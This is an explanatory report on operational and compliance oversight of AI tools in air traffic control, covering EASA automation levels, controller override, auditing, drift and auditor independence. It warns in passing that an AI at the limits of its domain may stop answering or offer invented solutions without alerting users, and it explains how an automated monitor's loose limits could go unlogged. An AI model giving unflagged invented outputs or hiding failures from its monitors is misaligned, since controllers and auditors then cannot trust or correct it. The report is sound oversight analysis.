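# Compliance oversight and operational oversight of AI in air traffic control

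## How air traffic services are run and where AI is used

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them in an orderly way through the air and on the ground. The organisations that run it have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict traffic, warn of conflicts and recommend actions to their staff. In operational oversight, controllers and supervisors watch an AI tool's output while they handle traffic and can overrule it. In compliance oversight, compliance officers, safety assurance teams and audit committees work away from live traffic and verify from evidence that the tool, and the human control over it, meet the rules. Both kinds of oversight depend on which part of the service the tool supports.

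### Separating aircraft and managing flow

Each air traffic controller is responsible for a runway, an approach path or a block of airspace called a sector, and must keep every aircraft there a minimum distance from the others. For aircraft at cruising height under radar, the minimum is usually five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The controller instructs pilots by radio to climb, turn, slow down or wait, and listens as they read the instruction back. Two people often share a busy sector, one speaking to aircraft while the other plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. A supervisor decides how many sectors to open, who sits at which position, and what to do when a radar feed drops out or a shift is short of staff, but rarely speaks to pilots.

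Flow management happens hours before aircraft reach a sector or runway. A sector can take only as many aircraft as its controllers can handle, and a runway can take only a limited number of landings an hour. Traffic managers compare forecast demand with these limits and, if demand is too high, hold flights at their departure airports, reroute them or space them out. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this nationally from its Air Traffic Control System Command Center. In Europe, the network manager is EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, which works with local staff at a flow management position in each control centre.

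The forecasts require a lot of computing. In March 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) estimated that a normal day on the European network involves 30,000 flights, five million position reports and roughly 300 million computed trajectories, each a path in three dimensions plus time. There are so many trajectories because the system recalculates a flight's path whenever an airport revises a taxi time or the aircraft strays from its predicted path, and because planners run many simulations in parallel.

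Mistakes have different consequences in managing traffic flow and in keeping aircraft apart. If a flow forecast is wrong, flights are delayed unnecessarily or a sector gets more traffic than its staff can handle, but controllers are still there to prevent a collision. If a controller accepts bad advice about two converging aircraft, only the pilots and the automatic collision alarms are left to prevent one.

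### Who answers for safety

These people work for a service provider, such as NATS in Britain or the FAA's Air Traffic Organization in the United States. An authority, a public body outside the provider's line of command, certifies or oversees the provider. In Britain this is the Civil Aviation Authority, and in the European Union national authorities share the work with EASA. In the United States, other offices of the FAA oversee the Air Traffic Organization, so the provider and the authority belong to the same agency.

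Each provider has one named person, called the accountable manager in European rules, who answers to the authority for the whole operation. This is usually the chief executive, because the post requires control over money and staff. Although controllers are responsible for the instructions they give pilots, the accountable manager is responsible for the training, staffing and equipment behind those instructions, including the decision to put an AI tool on a controller's screen.

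Much of that duty runs through a safety management system, the provider's formal arrangements for finding hazards and keeping risk under control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, prescribes the framework, and ICAO's *Annex 19* divides it into four parts:

- Safety policy and objectives: who is responsible for what, and what level of safety the provider is aiming for.
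- Safety risk management: before a provider installs a conflict-warning tool, staff work out what would happen if it missed a conflict or flooded the screen with false alarms, and decide how to control those risks.
- Safety assurance: once the tool is in service, staff measure whether the controls work.
- Safety promotion: training, and the sharing of safety lessons among staff.

ICAO breaks these parts into twelve elements and applies all of them to every provider, large or small.

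ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) set 26 November 2026 as the date the revised standards take effect. Under these standards, an air traffic provider's safety management system must be acceptable to the state that designates the provider. The provider must also describe the system, including its interfaces with other organisations. For an AI tool, one of those interfaces is with the supplier, who may hold the training data and control the updates. The annex recommends that providers specifically consider human performance when they set up and run the system. A state can notify ICAO that its own rules differ from a standard, so national practice varies.

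### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI tools by how much they decide. In a paper for the aviation directors of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) described four levels, from information automation at Level 0 to advanced automation at Level 3. The agency's 2024 guidance splits Levels 1, 2 and 3 into two sublevels each and sets out how much authority the human user keeps at each sublevel. Authority here means the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

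| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct user |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between actions | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions automatically under a person's direction | Full: the person can cross-check every decision and stop every action |
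| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions itself under supervision | Partial: the person can still stop every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a person can override it when safety requires | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

The most important boundary for present tools is between Levels 1 and 2. At Level 1 a person makes every decision, while at Level 2 the system can select and carry out an action, though the person can step in at any time. EASA rates a tool by the highest level it can reach, even if staff use only part of the tool, and tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt.

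The levels measure authority, and EASA grades the harm a software fault could do on a separate scale. A Level 1 display that controllers rely on all day may therefore need stricter assurance than a Level 2 tool with a trivial task. The rules for Level 3 are still mostly being drafted. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment its first guidance on operations in which the human is remote or absent. The guidance accompanies the specifications on AI trustworthiness that EASA proposed in November 2025.

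### Where providers use AI now

EASA has classified only two of the tools described here, EUROCONTROL's trajectory predictor and its approach spacing tool. This report classifies the others by applying EASA's definitions to descriptions from their developers or the press.

Flow prediction is the most established use of AI in air traffic services. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that controllers and flow managers were already using AI assistants, for example to improve trajectory forecasts. Santurbano's *Keynote Presentation* describes how EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace over part of north-western Europe, uses machine learning to help predict take-off times, the sectors a flight will skip and the detours that military activity will cause. For the network as a whole, EUROCONTROL trained a model on almost three years of flights to predict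 how fast each aircraft will climb and descend. EASA's guidance classifies this model as Level 1A because a more accurate forecast does not in itself suggest an action.

The FAA is moving in the same direction. In June 2026 it awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract for software and AI technology intended for the Command Center (Ryan 2026, *Duffy*). Such software is Level 1A if it only forecasts and Level 1B if it recommends which flights to move. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, said in September that AI would at first give controllers information and would not make operational decisions independently. If the FAA keeps to that, its tools will stay within Level 1.

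Conflict detection identifies pairs of aircraft whose paths will bring them too close. Conventional software has long done this, and much of the AI research now focuses on resolving these conflicts. In one trial, the French civil aviation school ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space had eight controllers work with a digital assistant for conflict resolution, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. The trial was part of JARVIS, a project of the European air traffic research partnership SESAR. An assistant that proposes a turn and leaves the controller to order it is at Level 1B. If it sent the order to the aircraft itself, it would be at Level 2.

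Two research programmes aim to automate more of the controller's work. The present aids at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre only detect conflicts. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would go further, and Santurbano listed automated conflict resolution as part of that project. The German aerospace centre DLR has built a "virtual partner" for radar controllers and tested it in validation exercises with European staff. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* (2026) states that the purpose is to let a single controller run the operation. The partner would be a Level 2 system if it acts as well as advises. Using a single controller would also remove the second person who watches the traffic in many sectors today.

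Arrival sequencing puts landing aircraft in order and sets the gaps between them. EUROCONTROL's approach spacing tool, a worked example in EASA's 2024 guidance, helps controllers set the gaps. Every aircraft leaves a turbulent wake, so the one behind must stay far enough back to avoid it. The older rule sets the gap as a distance, but in a strong headwind aircraft take longer to cover that distance, so fewer can land each hour. The newer rule sets the gap as a time, which machine learning helps convert into a distance by predicting how each aircraft will fly the last few miles. The controller's screen then shows one mark for the minimum separation and another for the recommended spacing, which allows for the gap shrinking as the leading aircraft slows down.

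EASA classified the separation mark as Level 1A because controllers already worked to a minimum and the tool only shows it in another form. It classified the spacing mark as Level 1B because the mark is new and controllers, who do not normally learn to calculate the spacing themselves, must rely on the tool. The whole tool therefore counts as Level 1B. The controller formally keeps full authority and may depart from the recommended spacing as long as the minimum holds, but a controller who has never calculated the spacing has little to check the recommendation against. EASA makes the general point that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

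Speech recognition turns the radio exchange between controller and pilot into text. Maastricht uses it in training. ATC Network's *Eurocontrol MUAC demonstrates training developments at Airspace World 2026* (2026) describes a system that captures how trainees communicate and combines this with eye-tracking, so that instructors can replay an exercise and discuss it. The programme of *Session 5* (2026), part of an aviation safety meeting in July, also lists a talk by the centre's simulator coordinator, Frederick De Cock, on using both techniques to measure situational awareness. This use is Level 0 for live traffic, since no decision about an aircraft depends on it, but closer to Level 1A for an instructor who uses the analysis to judge a trainee.

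In a remote tower, controllers watch an airport through camera feeds, sometimes from many miles away, and software can analyze the same video. In 2020, the technology company Indra announced a system that reports anomalies such as an aircraft approaching without its landing gear down. Air Traffic Technology International (2024) described both this system and TRUSTY, an EU-funded project due to run into 2026. TRUSTY aimed to provide remote towers with machine-learning models whose output comes with an explanation.

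The same kind of machine vision is reaching conventional towers. NATS is testing a system called Aimee at Heathrow, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*. Its cameras cover every direction around the tower at once, which no controller can do, and it flags possible conflicts so that the controller knows where to look. Tools that only report or flag are at Level 1A. The magazine also suggests that Aimee might one day take the next step itself, which would put it at Level 2 or higher.

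### Why learned software is harder to check

Engineers check conventional software by writing down what it must do, tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and testing the result. They cannot trace a learned model's behaviour in this way, because developers do not write it line by line. They choose the examples and the training method, and the model learns its behaviour from the data, so a gap in the examples can become a gap in the behaviour. A trained model may always give the same output for the same input. However, as EASA explains in the roadmap, its output for a new input depends on how that input relates to the training data, and can surprise the people who built it. Traditional safety analysis is also of limited help. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues point out in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that its methods were developed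 for physical components that break, whereas the safety of an AI component depends on how it interacts with other systems, with people and with conditions on the day. A model can give a dangerous answer even when nothing is broken. It can also get worse without anyone changing it, when routes, aircraft types or data feeds change after approval.

EUROCONTROL did not have enough data to prove that the learned models in its approach spacing tool were safe for every combination of wind, runway, aircraft type and airline. The tool therefore uses them only in conditions where tests on separate data met the error targets. In all other conditions, it uses a more cautious calculation without machine learning.

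## What operational oversight and compliance oversight each mean

People oversee EUROCONTROL's approach spacing tool in two ways. The controller provides operational oversight by deciding, for each pair of landing aircraft, whether to follow the gap on the screen. Compliance oversight means establishing that the whole arrangement meets its requirements, including that the tool stops using its learned models when conditions move outside the tested range and that controllers know how to work with it when that happens.

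### Operational oversight

Operational oversight means watching live traffic and the AI tool's output, with the power to accept or reject an output or switch the tool off. A controller judges individual recommendations, a supervisor judges whether controllers should be using the tool at a given time, and a traffic manager judges whether a forecast is good enough to justify holding flights on the ground.

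The US regulator, the FAA, uses the term more narrowly. *Administration of Facilities*, part of its rules for running control facilities, makes operational oversight the duty of whoever is in charge of the watch. This duty calls for "intentional engagement, situational awareness, and accountability". Situational awareness here means continually taking in information, fitting it into a mental picture and using that picture to anticipate events. A manager, a supervisor or a designated controller can be in charge, and a controller who works alone is in charge while also handling the traffic. The tasks include listening to the radio when workload permits, correcting mistakes on the spot, managing the volume of traffic, and configuring equipment and reporting its status. The FAA did not write this list for AI, but an AI tool is equipment, and the person in charge has to keep track of its recommendations.

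The FAA counts someone as available to supervise only when that person is physically in the operational area and able to do the job. Anyone who leaves must hand over to another qualified person, and paperwork must not interfere with operational duties. The assignment rules, which the FAA's *Watch Supervision Assignments* (2025) revised from August 2025, also require facility managers to report every period in which they could not staff supervision as a separate job. A supervisor who is also talking to aircraft has little attention left to notice when a tool starts behaving oddly.

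### Compliance oversight

In compliance oversight, people outside the operational chain use evidence to verify that the service provider meets its requirements, and they report failures so that someone corrects them. The operational chain is the line of command from the controller through the supervisor to the operation's managers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, requires every provider to have a function that monitors whether the organisation meets the applicable requirements and whether its procedures are adequate. Findings, which are recorded failures to meet a requirement, go to the accountable manager. Without the duty to judge adequacy, a provider could follow a bad procedure perfectly and pass every check. The regulation also defines the "functional system" behind a service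 as procedures, people and equipment. An auditor who examines an AI tool therefore has to examine how controllers use it as well as how the software performs.

SMATSA, which runs air traffic services in Serbia and Montenegro, assigns compliance oversight to its Quality Management and Compliance Monitoring Department. According to SMATSA's *Compliance Monitoring*, the department covers EU regulations on air traffic services, controller licensing and training, air operations and aircraft maintenance (the company also operates calibration flights). A new AI tool would fall under at least the rules on air traffic services and controller training.

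Much of the evidence for compliance is written. The UK CAA's *Compliance Matrix UK Regulation (EU) No 2017/373* is a form on which a provider names the document that demonstrates compliance with each requirement. For a requirement that controllers can override a tool, the provider might cite a page of the operations manual. That page proves only that a procedure exists. Checking whether controllers follow it requires reading the logs, talking to staff or watching a shift. EASA's *Annex III to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017), the guidance that accompanies the European regulation, therefore lists manuals, logs, records and training standards among the things to monitor. It also gives compliance staff access to every part of the provider and, where necessary, to its contractors. If the provider has bought an AI tool from a contractor, the contractor may hold the most important records.

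Results also go to the audit committee, the part of a governing board that receives audit results and questions management about them.

| | Operational oversight | Compliance oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Live traffic and the tool's output about it | Conformity of the tool, the procedures and the human control with requirements |
| Timescale | Seconds for a controller, hours for a supervisor or traffic manager | Weeks for one audit, years for a full programme of them |
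| Evidence | Radar picture, radio, weather, the tool's display, knowledge of the sector | Logs, test results, training records, manuals, interviews, sampled observation |
| Powers | Accept or reject an output, change the traffic plan, switch the tool off | Obtain records and access, record a finding, report to the accountable manager and the audit committee |
| Standard of success | Aircraft stay separated and traffic keeps moving | The conclusion follows from the evidence, and failures reach someone who must correct them |
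| Typical way of failing | Missing a bad output, or trusting it, under time pressure | Passing a tool on documents that do not match how staff use it |

Operational oversight and compliance oversight can take place at the same workstation. The FAA's *Air Traffic Organization (ATO) Quality Control* (2020) lists direct observation of operations among the methods of a compliance check, so an auditor may sit behind a controller and look at the same screen. The controller uses the screen to decide what the aircraft should do next, while the auditor treats the session as a sample of how people work with the AI tool and writes it up afterwards.

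### How safety assurance differs

Safety assurance, one part of a safety management system, can find danger even where nobody has broken a rule. The FAA's tools for it include Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA), a system that automatically analyses radar and other surveillance data. As defined in 2020, ARIA identifies operations that represent potential safety risk "even if technically deemed compliant". It examines the geometry between aircraft together with their speed, altitude and trajectory.

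Suppose two jets converge fast until a controller turns one away at the last moment, and they pass 5.2 nautical miles apart where the minimum is five. The controller kept the minimum, so a compliance auditor checking separation has nothing to record. ARIA could still flag the event. Quality assurance staff would then review it and might refer it for a fuller analysis of how severe and how likely the danger was, and how well the barriers against a collision worked. Conversely, a controller whose refresher course on the AI tool lapsed last week is in breach of a training rule but may be using the tool well.

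The European Commission's regulation requires a provider to monitor compliance and, in an adjacent clause, to monitor how its functional system behaves. If the system underperforms, the provider must remove the cause or reduce the effect. The UK CAA uses a separate form to ask providers which of their documents set out safety assurance. EASA lists the usual monitoring methods: staff reports, studies of broad safety concerns, audits of safety controls, surveys of problem areas and staff opinion, and reviews of trends while a provider introduces new technology. An AI tool's first months in service are an obvious time for a trend review.

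A normal operations safety survey records threats and errors that incident reports leave out. A trained observer sits near a controller during an ordinary shift and notes these threats and errors and how the controller handles them. As SKYbrary's *NOSS Operating Characteristics* explains, controllers may refuse to be observed, observers record no names, and the provider may never use the data for discipline. If a reportable incident occurs, the observation ends and its data stay out of the survey, because the provider's other reporting channels cover the incident. Such a survey could reveal that controllers routinely work around a poor AI recommendation, which nobody would report because each workaround succeeds.

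The same people often do both kinds of work. EASA lets one person head both compliance monitoring and safety management, provided the accountable manager gives both functions enough resources. Even then, a team is doing compliance work when it measures a tool's false alarms against the approved limit, and safety assurance when it asks whether controllers can cope with that many false alarms.

### How the authority's oversight differs

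The provider carries out the compliance oversight described so far. The authority also does its own audits, which the European regulation requires to be independent of the provider's internal audits. The planning cycle is normally no longer than 24 months. The authority can extend it to 36 months for a provider with a good record, and to 48 months if the provider also has an approved system for continuously reporting its safety performance and compliance.

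The European Commission's rules require these audits to determine three things, which work well as a guide to checking human control of AI. If a rule says controllers must be able to detect and reject a bad recommendation, the auditor checks whether the provider's written arrangements satisfy the rule, whether controllers follow those arrangements, and whether the results are what the arrangements were meant to produce. A provider can pass on the first two points and fail on the last if controllers cross-check every recommendation as prescribed and still miss the bad ones.

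An internal compliance officer can ask the same questions as the authority but has less power to act on the answers. When a provider changes its functional system, it must notify the authority. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider may put it into service only after the authority approves the argument for it.

Each FAA facility checks its own compliance every year, which the FAA calls an internal compliance verification. Regional quality control groups carry out external verifications when data point to a problem. The word "external" can mislead, because it means only outside the facility. The regional groups belong to the same provider, the Air Traffic Organization, so their checks are not the authority's oversight. A facility's check on itself is also a weak form of compliance oversight, because its own managers appoint the team.

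### Two senses of "human in the loop"

A human is usually said to be in the loop when a person must approve an AI output, or can overrule it, before it takes effect. The European regulation uses the phrase this way for weather stations, where a semi-automatic observing system needs a human in the loop to issue its reports. A controller who accepts or rejects a recommended turn has the same role.

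The phrase can also describe a reviewer who decides whether the test results, logs and training records justify using the tool, or continuing to use it. Aircraft are not waiting while the reviewer decides. Having the approving controller does not meet the need for this review, for several reasons, but a provider may be tempted to treat it as met and to tell its board or the authority that a human checks everything the AI does.

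Evidence that an AI tool is getting worse may be visible only in pooled records, which a controller approving outputs one at a time does not see. Suppose a conflict detection tool misses one conflict in a thousand, and a controller deals with 3,000 conflicts a year, so about three misses are expected. If the miss rate doubles, the expected number rises to six, but (assuming the misses are independent) about one controller in seven would still meet three or fewer that year and have no reason to suspect a change. A reviewer who pools the records of 200 such controllers would see the total rise from about 600 to about 1,200, an increase that chance could not explain.

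Approval also covers only what the tool displays, so it lets a controller reject a bad warning but not detect a missing one. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that an AI system at the limits of its operational domain (the declared conditions in which it is approved for use) may stop giving answers or offer invented solutions without alerting the user. A controller might catch an invented solution, but a conflict display that has stopped giving warnings looks the same as one with no conflicts to show.

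The approvals are also poor evidence. If controllers accept 98 per cent of a tool's recommendations, the tool may be excellent or the controllers may have stopped checking, a habit that research on over-reliance has examined closely, and the log looks the same in both cases. To distinguish them, someone has to compare the accepted recommendations with what a careful controller would have done, or test what happens when the tool is wrong. The controllers on duty cannot do this themselves, because the test measures their own vigilance.

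Finally, the reviewer needs information that is not available at a control position. EASA suggests that authorities ask how a developer selected and labelled the training data, how the provider will detect drift (changes after approval that mean a tool may no longer perform as it did in testing), and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A controller may have a well-founded opinion on the last question. Controllers also notice oddities that no performance indicator was designed to catch, which makes their reports some of the best evidence a reviewer can get, but someone still has to collect the reports, compare them and decide what to conclude from them.

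Compliance oversight cannot replace operational oversight either. Even a good review comes after the aircraft have passed, and a tool that met every requirement last month can still give a bad answer today.

### Why compliance staff have no live control

The main argument against letting compliance reviewers switch the tool off, even though they understand its weaknesses well, is that they could end up reviewing their own decisions. If a compliance officer orders the tool off on a busy Friday, delays may build up, and controllers who have grown used to the tool may make mistakes without it. Whoever audits that day must judge whether the decision was justified, whether the officer followed the procedure and whether staff were ready to work unaided. If the officer does the audit, even a scrupulous one has a motive to find the decision reasonable, and is likely to overlook again whatever they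 overlooked on the Friday.

Leaving the tool on creates the same difficulty. Once an officer can stop a tool, each shift on which it stays on is partly the officer's decision, and an officer who later found that it had been unsafe all along would be implicated by that finding. EASA's guidance reflects the principle by requiring that people not directly involved in an activity audit it, and by advising that the compliance manager not be a line manager.

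A second, more practical argument is that controllers need to know whose instructions to follow. An officer who may not be currently qualified on the sector, and who has not been following the traffic, would be a second source of orders when confusion is most dangerous.

The self-review argument shows that nobody should audit an activity they took part in, but not that compliance staff must never touch an operation. A provider could in principle let an officer intervene and send a colleague to audit the event. European guidance also makes an exception for small organisations: in a provider with a simple enough operation, the accountable manager may personally do the compliance monitoring, if competent. EASA accepts this self-review at the top of the organisation so that a tiny provider does not have to hire a separate auditor. In a large provider, giving compliance staff live control would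 sacrifice their independence for little gain, since qualified people with the same power are already in the room.

The objection to keeping compliance staff out of operations is that delay reduces safety. Compliance procedures take days. Under the FAA's 2020 order, an external team has ten working days to submit its report, and a facility has seven calendar days to respond to a finding in the highest risk category. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so from 40 miles apart they would break the five-mile separation minimum in just over two minutes. It would be absurd for a compliance officer who saw that coming to respond by filing a finding.

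Anyone may report an immediate danger to the person in charge. Reporting takes seconds and leaves the decision with someone who knows the rest of the traffic. Similarly, under the FAA order, an external team that observes a significant safety risk advises the facility manager and then concentrates on that problem, even if it lies outside the planned scope of the check. If the danger is only minutes away, the facility manager is probably the wrong person to tell, and the compliance officer should speak to the controller or the supervisor on watch.

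This answers the objection when the supervisor is present and listens. It is a weaker answer when the supervisor disagrees, or when the danger comes from how the tool behaves in general and the supervisor sees nothing wrong on the screen. The officer then has to go to managers who can withdraw the tool, which causes a delay. Giving the officer a switch would remove that delay, but it would also let the officer overrule someone with a fuller view of the traffic. A fast route to a senior manager on call deals with most of the problem with fewer drawbacks.

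### Five hard cases

A supervisor who switches off an arrival sequencing tool during a storm, because aircraft are deviating around the weather and the proposed order keeps changing, is exercising operational oversight. This is true even if the supervisor is following a rule, such as an operational domain that excludes thunderstorms, because applying a limit to current traffic is part of running the operation. Compliance oversight begins later, when someone verifies that the supervisor had a procedure for switching the tool off, that the record gives the time and the reason, and that controllers had practised working without it. The FAA already reviews traffic management measures this way, checking afterwards whether the triggers were appropriate and whether staff coordinated the measure and told the people affected. If the tool malfunctioned in a way that may have endangered safety, European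 rules also require the provider to report it to the authority within 72 hours, except in exceptional circumstances. If supervisors turn the tool off in every storm although its approval covers storms, safety assurance staff should ask whether the approval was too broad.

A compliance officer is watching staff use a conflict resolution tool when it recommends a climb into the path of another aircraft, and the controller seems about to accept. The officer should speak up at once but should not touch the controls. Observers on normal operations safety surveys follow a similar rule. They stay unobtrusive and give the controller a reasonable chance to resolve a situation, but they point it out if the controller seems unlikely to resolve it in time. Speaking up does not make the officer a controller, because the controller still decides, but it does make the officer a witness to the event and,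 in a small way, a participant. A colleague should therefore assess the event, using the officer's account as evidence alongside the radar and voice recordings.

The work of an analyst who finds drift is harder to classify. Suppose a trajectory predictor had an average error of 0.5 nautical miles at approval, the limit is 1.0, and over six months the error has risen to 0.8 as airlines changed their fleets. The tool is still within its limit, so there is no finding to record against its accuracy. Safety assurance exists for this situation, and the analyst should report the trend and its likely cause before the error reaches the limit.

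Compliance questions can still follow. EASA distinguishes underperformance caused by a flaw in the system itself from underperformance caused by a flaw in the argument that justified an earlier change to it. A safety case is the structured argument that the tool is acceptably safe for its stated use. If it relied on the assumption that traffic would continue to resemble the training data, that assumption has failed even though the error is still within its limit. The provider then has to repair the argument or change the tool. A provider might reply that a tool within its limit is not underperforming, and the regulation does not explicitly settle the point. The provider's position would be harder to defend if it had no way to notice the trend. The rules that EASA proposed in November 2025 would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them,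 according to the agency's comments to Halldale.

A controller can also be right to override a tool and still break procedure. Under the provider's manual, controllers must keep to the tool's recommended spacing unless a supervisor agrees to a change. A controller sees the leading aircraft slow down early and turns the following one away without asking the supervisor, because there is no time. This is a success for operational oversight but a departure from the manual for compliance oversight. An auditor should record the departure even though it ended well, because the audit is meant to check conformity and the next controller who skips the supervisor might be wrong.

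Compliance monitoring covers whether procedures are adequate as well as whether staff follow them, so the auditor's finding may belong against the manual, which made no allowance for urgent cases. The auditor should judge the controller's action by what the controller could see at the time, which requires the radar replay and the controller's own explanation. Controllers will give honest explanations only if they can do so safely. EASA wants a provider's policy to include a commitment that the purpose of reporting is to improve, not to blame individuals. If a provider punishes a justified override, its staff will learn to follow the tool, and the provider will lose the human control it promised the authority.

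The last case seems to involve no people. A provider installs an automated monitor that checks each recommendation against fixed limits, blocks those that break them and logs every breach. Blocking is an operational function because it changes what the controller sees while the aircraft are still moving. The monitor is therefore part of the functional system, and the provider must notify the authority of any change to its limits. The log is evidence for compliance oversight. Neither blocking nor logging is oversight in itself, since the monitor cannot determine whether its limits are right.

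Combining the functions recreates the self-review problem in software. If someone sets a limit too loosely, the monitor lets a dangerous recommendation through and also fails to log it, so the auditor sees a clean record. The log therefore cannot prove that the blocking works. An auditor needs a sample of the tool's raw recommendations, including those that passed, and an independent way of judging them. EASA takes a similar position on AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but one that people rely on in safety-related work without such verification should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. That principle would apply to this monitor's blocking function and, if auditors rely on it, to the log. The controller also needs a signal when the monitor blocks something, because an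 empty screen could otherwise mean either that the tool had no advice or that its advice was unsafe. ARIA avoids most of these difficulties because it only flags operations for people to review and does not intervene in live traffic.

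## How independent the people who check must be

A provider can give an auditor some kinds of independence and withhold others. For example, an auditor may be independent of the controllers on duty but still depend on the manager who bought the AI tool.

### The parts of independence

The reporting line determines who receives a bad result and who appraises the checker. A compliance officer who works for the head of operations must report findings about a tool to the person who may have promised the board that it would cut delays. Budget pressure is harder to see. A manager who cannot suppress a finding may still be able to cancel the site visits or the outside specialist needed to produce it.

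A right to request records does not guarantee access to them. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the FAA's oversight of maintenance at United Airlines. According to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*, FAA inspectors had trouble getting consistent access to the airline's safety data, and some did not know they could request it. The audit concerned airline maintenance, but auditors of an AI tool could also miss records because they don't know they can request them.

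Protection from retaliation must cover both checkers and the people who talk to them. A controller who tells a checker that colleagues have stopped reading a tool's warnings risks a worse roster or a lost promotion, and neither would look like punishment in the records.

The people who check the system must not have built or run it, which extends the ban on reviewing their own work beyond operational staff. Anyone who chose the tool, wrote its safety case, set its alarm limits or advised the supplier has a past decision to defend.

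Independence also depends on technical competence. An auditor who cannot interpret the evidence must rely on someone else to do it, usually the team that produced it. Even with a secure budget and access to every file, such an auditor may only repeat the developer's account.

### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, publishes the Three Lines Model, a widely used scheme for separating these roles. It issued the current version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The table takes its description of each line from *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) and applies it to an air traffic service provider.

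| Line | Role in the model | At a provider | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Owns and manages risk in daily work | Controllers, supervisors, traffic managers, the engineers who maintain the AI tool, and their managers | The accountable manager, through the head of operations |
| Second | Gives expert support, monitors and challenges the first line | Safety and compliance staff | The accountable manager |
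| Third | Gives independent assurance and advice, and takes no management decisions | Internal audit | The board, through its audit committee |

Compliance staff belong in the second line rather than the third, even though they carry out audits, because they answer to management. They can report that a control room ignored the limits on a tool. It is harder for them to report that the accountable manager approved the tool too early, since that manager receives their findings and controls their budget. Internal audit can examine the approval, including whether compliance staff challenged it.

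The IIA's *Three Lines Model*, which was replaced by a new version in July, based internal audit's independence on accountability to the governing body, unrestricted access to people and data, and freedom from interference in planning and conducting audits. The new version keeps the reporting line to the board. Mims calls this functional reporting, which usually means that the board approves the audit plan and the choice of chief auditor, while an executive may still handle matters such as expenses.

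Not every provider can afford three separate groups. The IIA says internal audit is not required for all organisations, and it allows a chief auditor to take on second-line work if safeguards protect the audit function's independence. If a chief auditor also ran compliance monitoring, for example, the audit committee would need someone else to audit that work.

All three lines can rely on a single piece of evidence. Suppose a supplier tests its conflict detection tool and reports that it misses one conflict in a thousand. Operations accepts the figure, compliance staff confirm that the test report is on file, and internal audit confirms that compliance staff did so. After all three checks, the supplier is still the only one that has tested the tool. The IIA encourages the lines to coordinate and rely on each other's work, which avoids duplication and helps reveal gaps. But this also makes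 it easier to mistake repeated checks of one figure for independent evidence, unless someone keeps track of where each figure came from.

### The European duty to monitor compliance

European law requires part of the second line. Under ATM/ANS.OR.B.005, the section of the European Commission's regulation on management systems, a provider must monitor compliance and report findings to the accountable manager so that corrective action follows.

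The regulation leaves the details to EASA, which publishes "acceptable means of compliance". These describe one way to meet a rule, and a provider may use another if it can show the authority that it still meets the rule. Under EASA's 2017 version, the accountable manager appoints someone to manage compliance monitoring. That person should have direct access to the accountable manager, and relevant knowledge and experience of both the provider's activities and compliance monitoring.

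Along with the access to records and the bar on self-review described earlier, this gives compliance staff a good deal of independence from operations but much less from the accountable manager. The competence requirement is also so general that a compliance manager with a background in controller licensing could meet it without knowing how to test a learned model.

The regulation requires a management system proportionate to the provider's size, the complexity of its work and the risks involved, so EASA makes an exception for simple operations and lets the accountable manager do the compliance monitoring personally. This exception carries more risk once a small provider buys an AI tool. At a single-airport provider with a video system that flags objects on the runway, the person who signed the contract might also check whether the system meets its requirements. The authority's audits would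 then be the only check by someone with no stake in the purchase, and they may be spread over a two-year cycle. A small provider could reduce the problem cheaply by asking a neighbouring provider's compliance officer to review that one system.

### What an audit committee can ask for

An audit committee has authority over management but has little time and usually little technical knowledge. It can approve the audit plan, meet the chief auditor without executives present, and insist on a second opinion at the provider's expense. The IIA's *Governing the Internal Audit Function*, written for boards, argues that a sound reporting structure helps an organisation reduce risk before a problem reaches regulators, shareholders or the press.

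Some of the most useful questions about an AI tool need no technical background. The committee can ask who tested the tool and who paid them, whether the supplier has changed the model since approval, and who decided that the change needed no new test. It can ask whether compliance staff ever advised a delay and, if so, who overruled them. Vague answers would be a reason to commission an audit.

The committee cannot judge on its own whether the training data include enough days of strong crosswind, or whether a controller has time to notice a bad recommendation. Even a simple figure can mislead it, such as a report from management that a conflict detection tool is 99.9 per cent accurate. If only 100 of the 100,000 pairs of aircraft compared were in conflict, a tool that never gave a warning would also score 99.9 per cent, because it would be right about the other 99,900. A statistician would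 ask how many of the 100 conflicts the tool found, but a board member with a background in finance might not.

The committee can still judge the people who advise it. It can ask two qualified advisers who don't share an employer to examine the same evidence separately and then explain any disagreement. It should also ask what each adviser examined directly, because their agreement means little if both relied on the supplier's summary.

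### Operator and overseer in one US agency

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization (ATO) has no company board above it. Three bodies do most of the checking, each further removed from daily operations than the one before.

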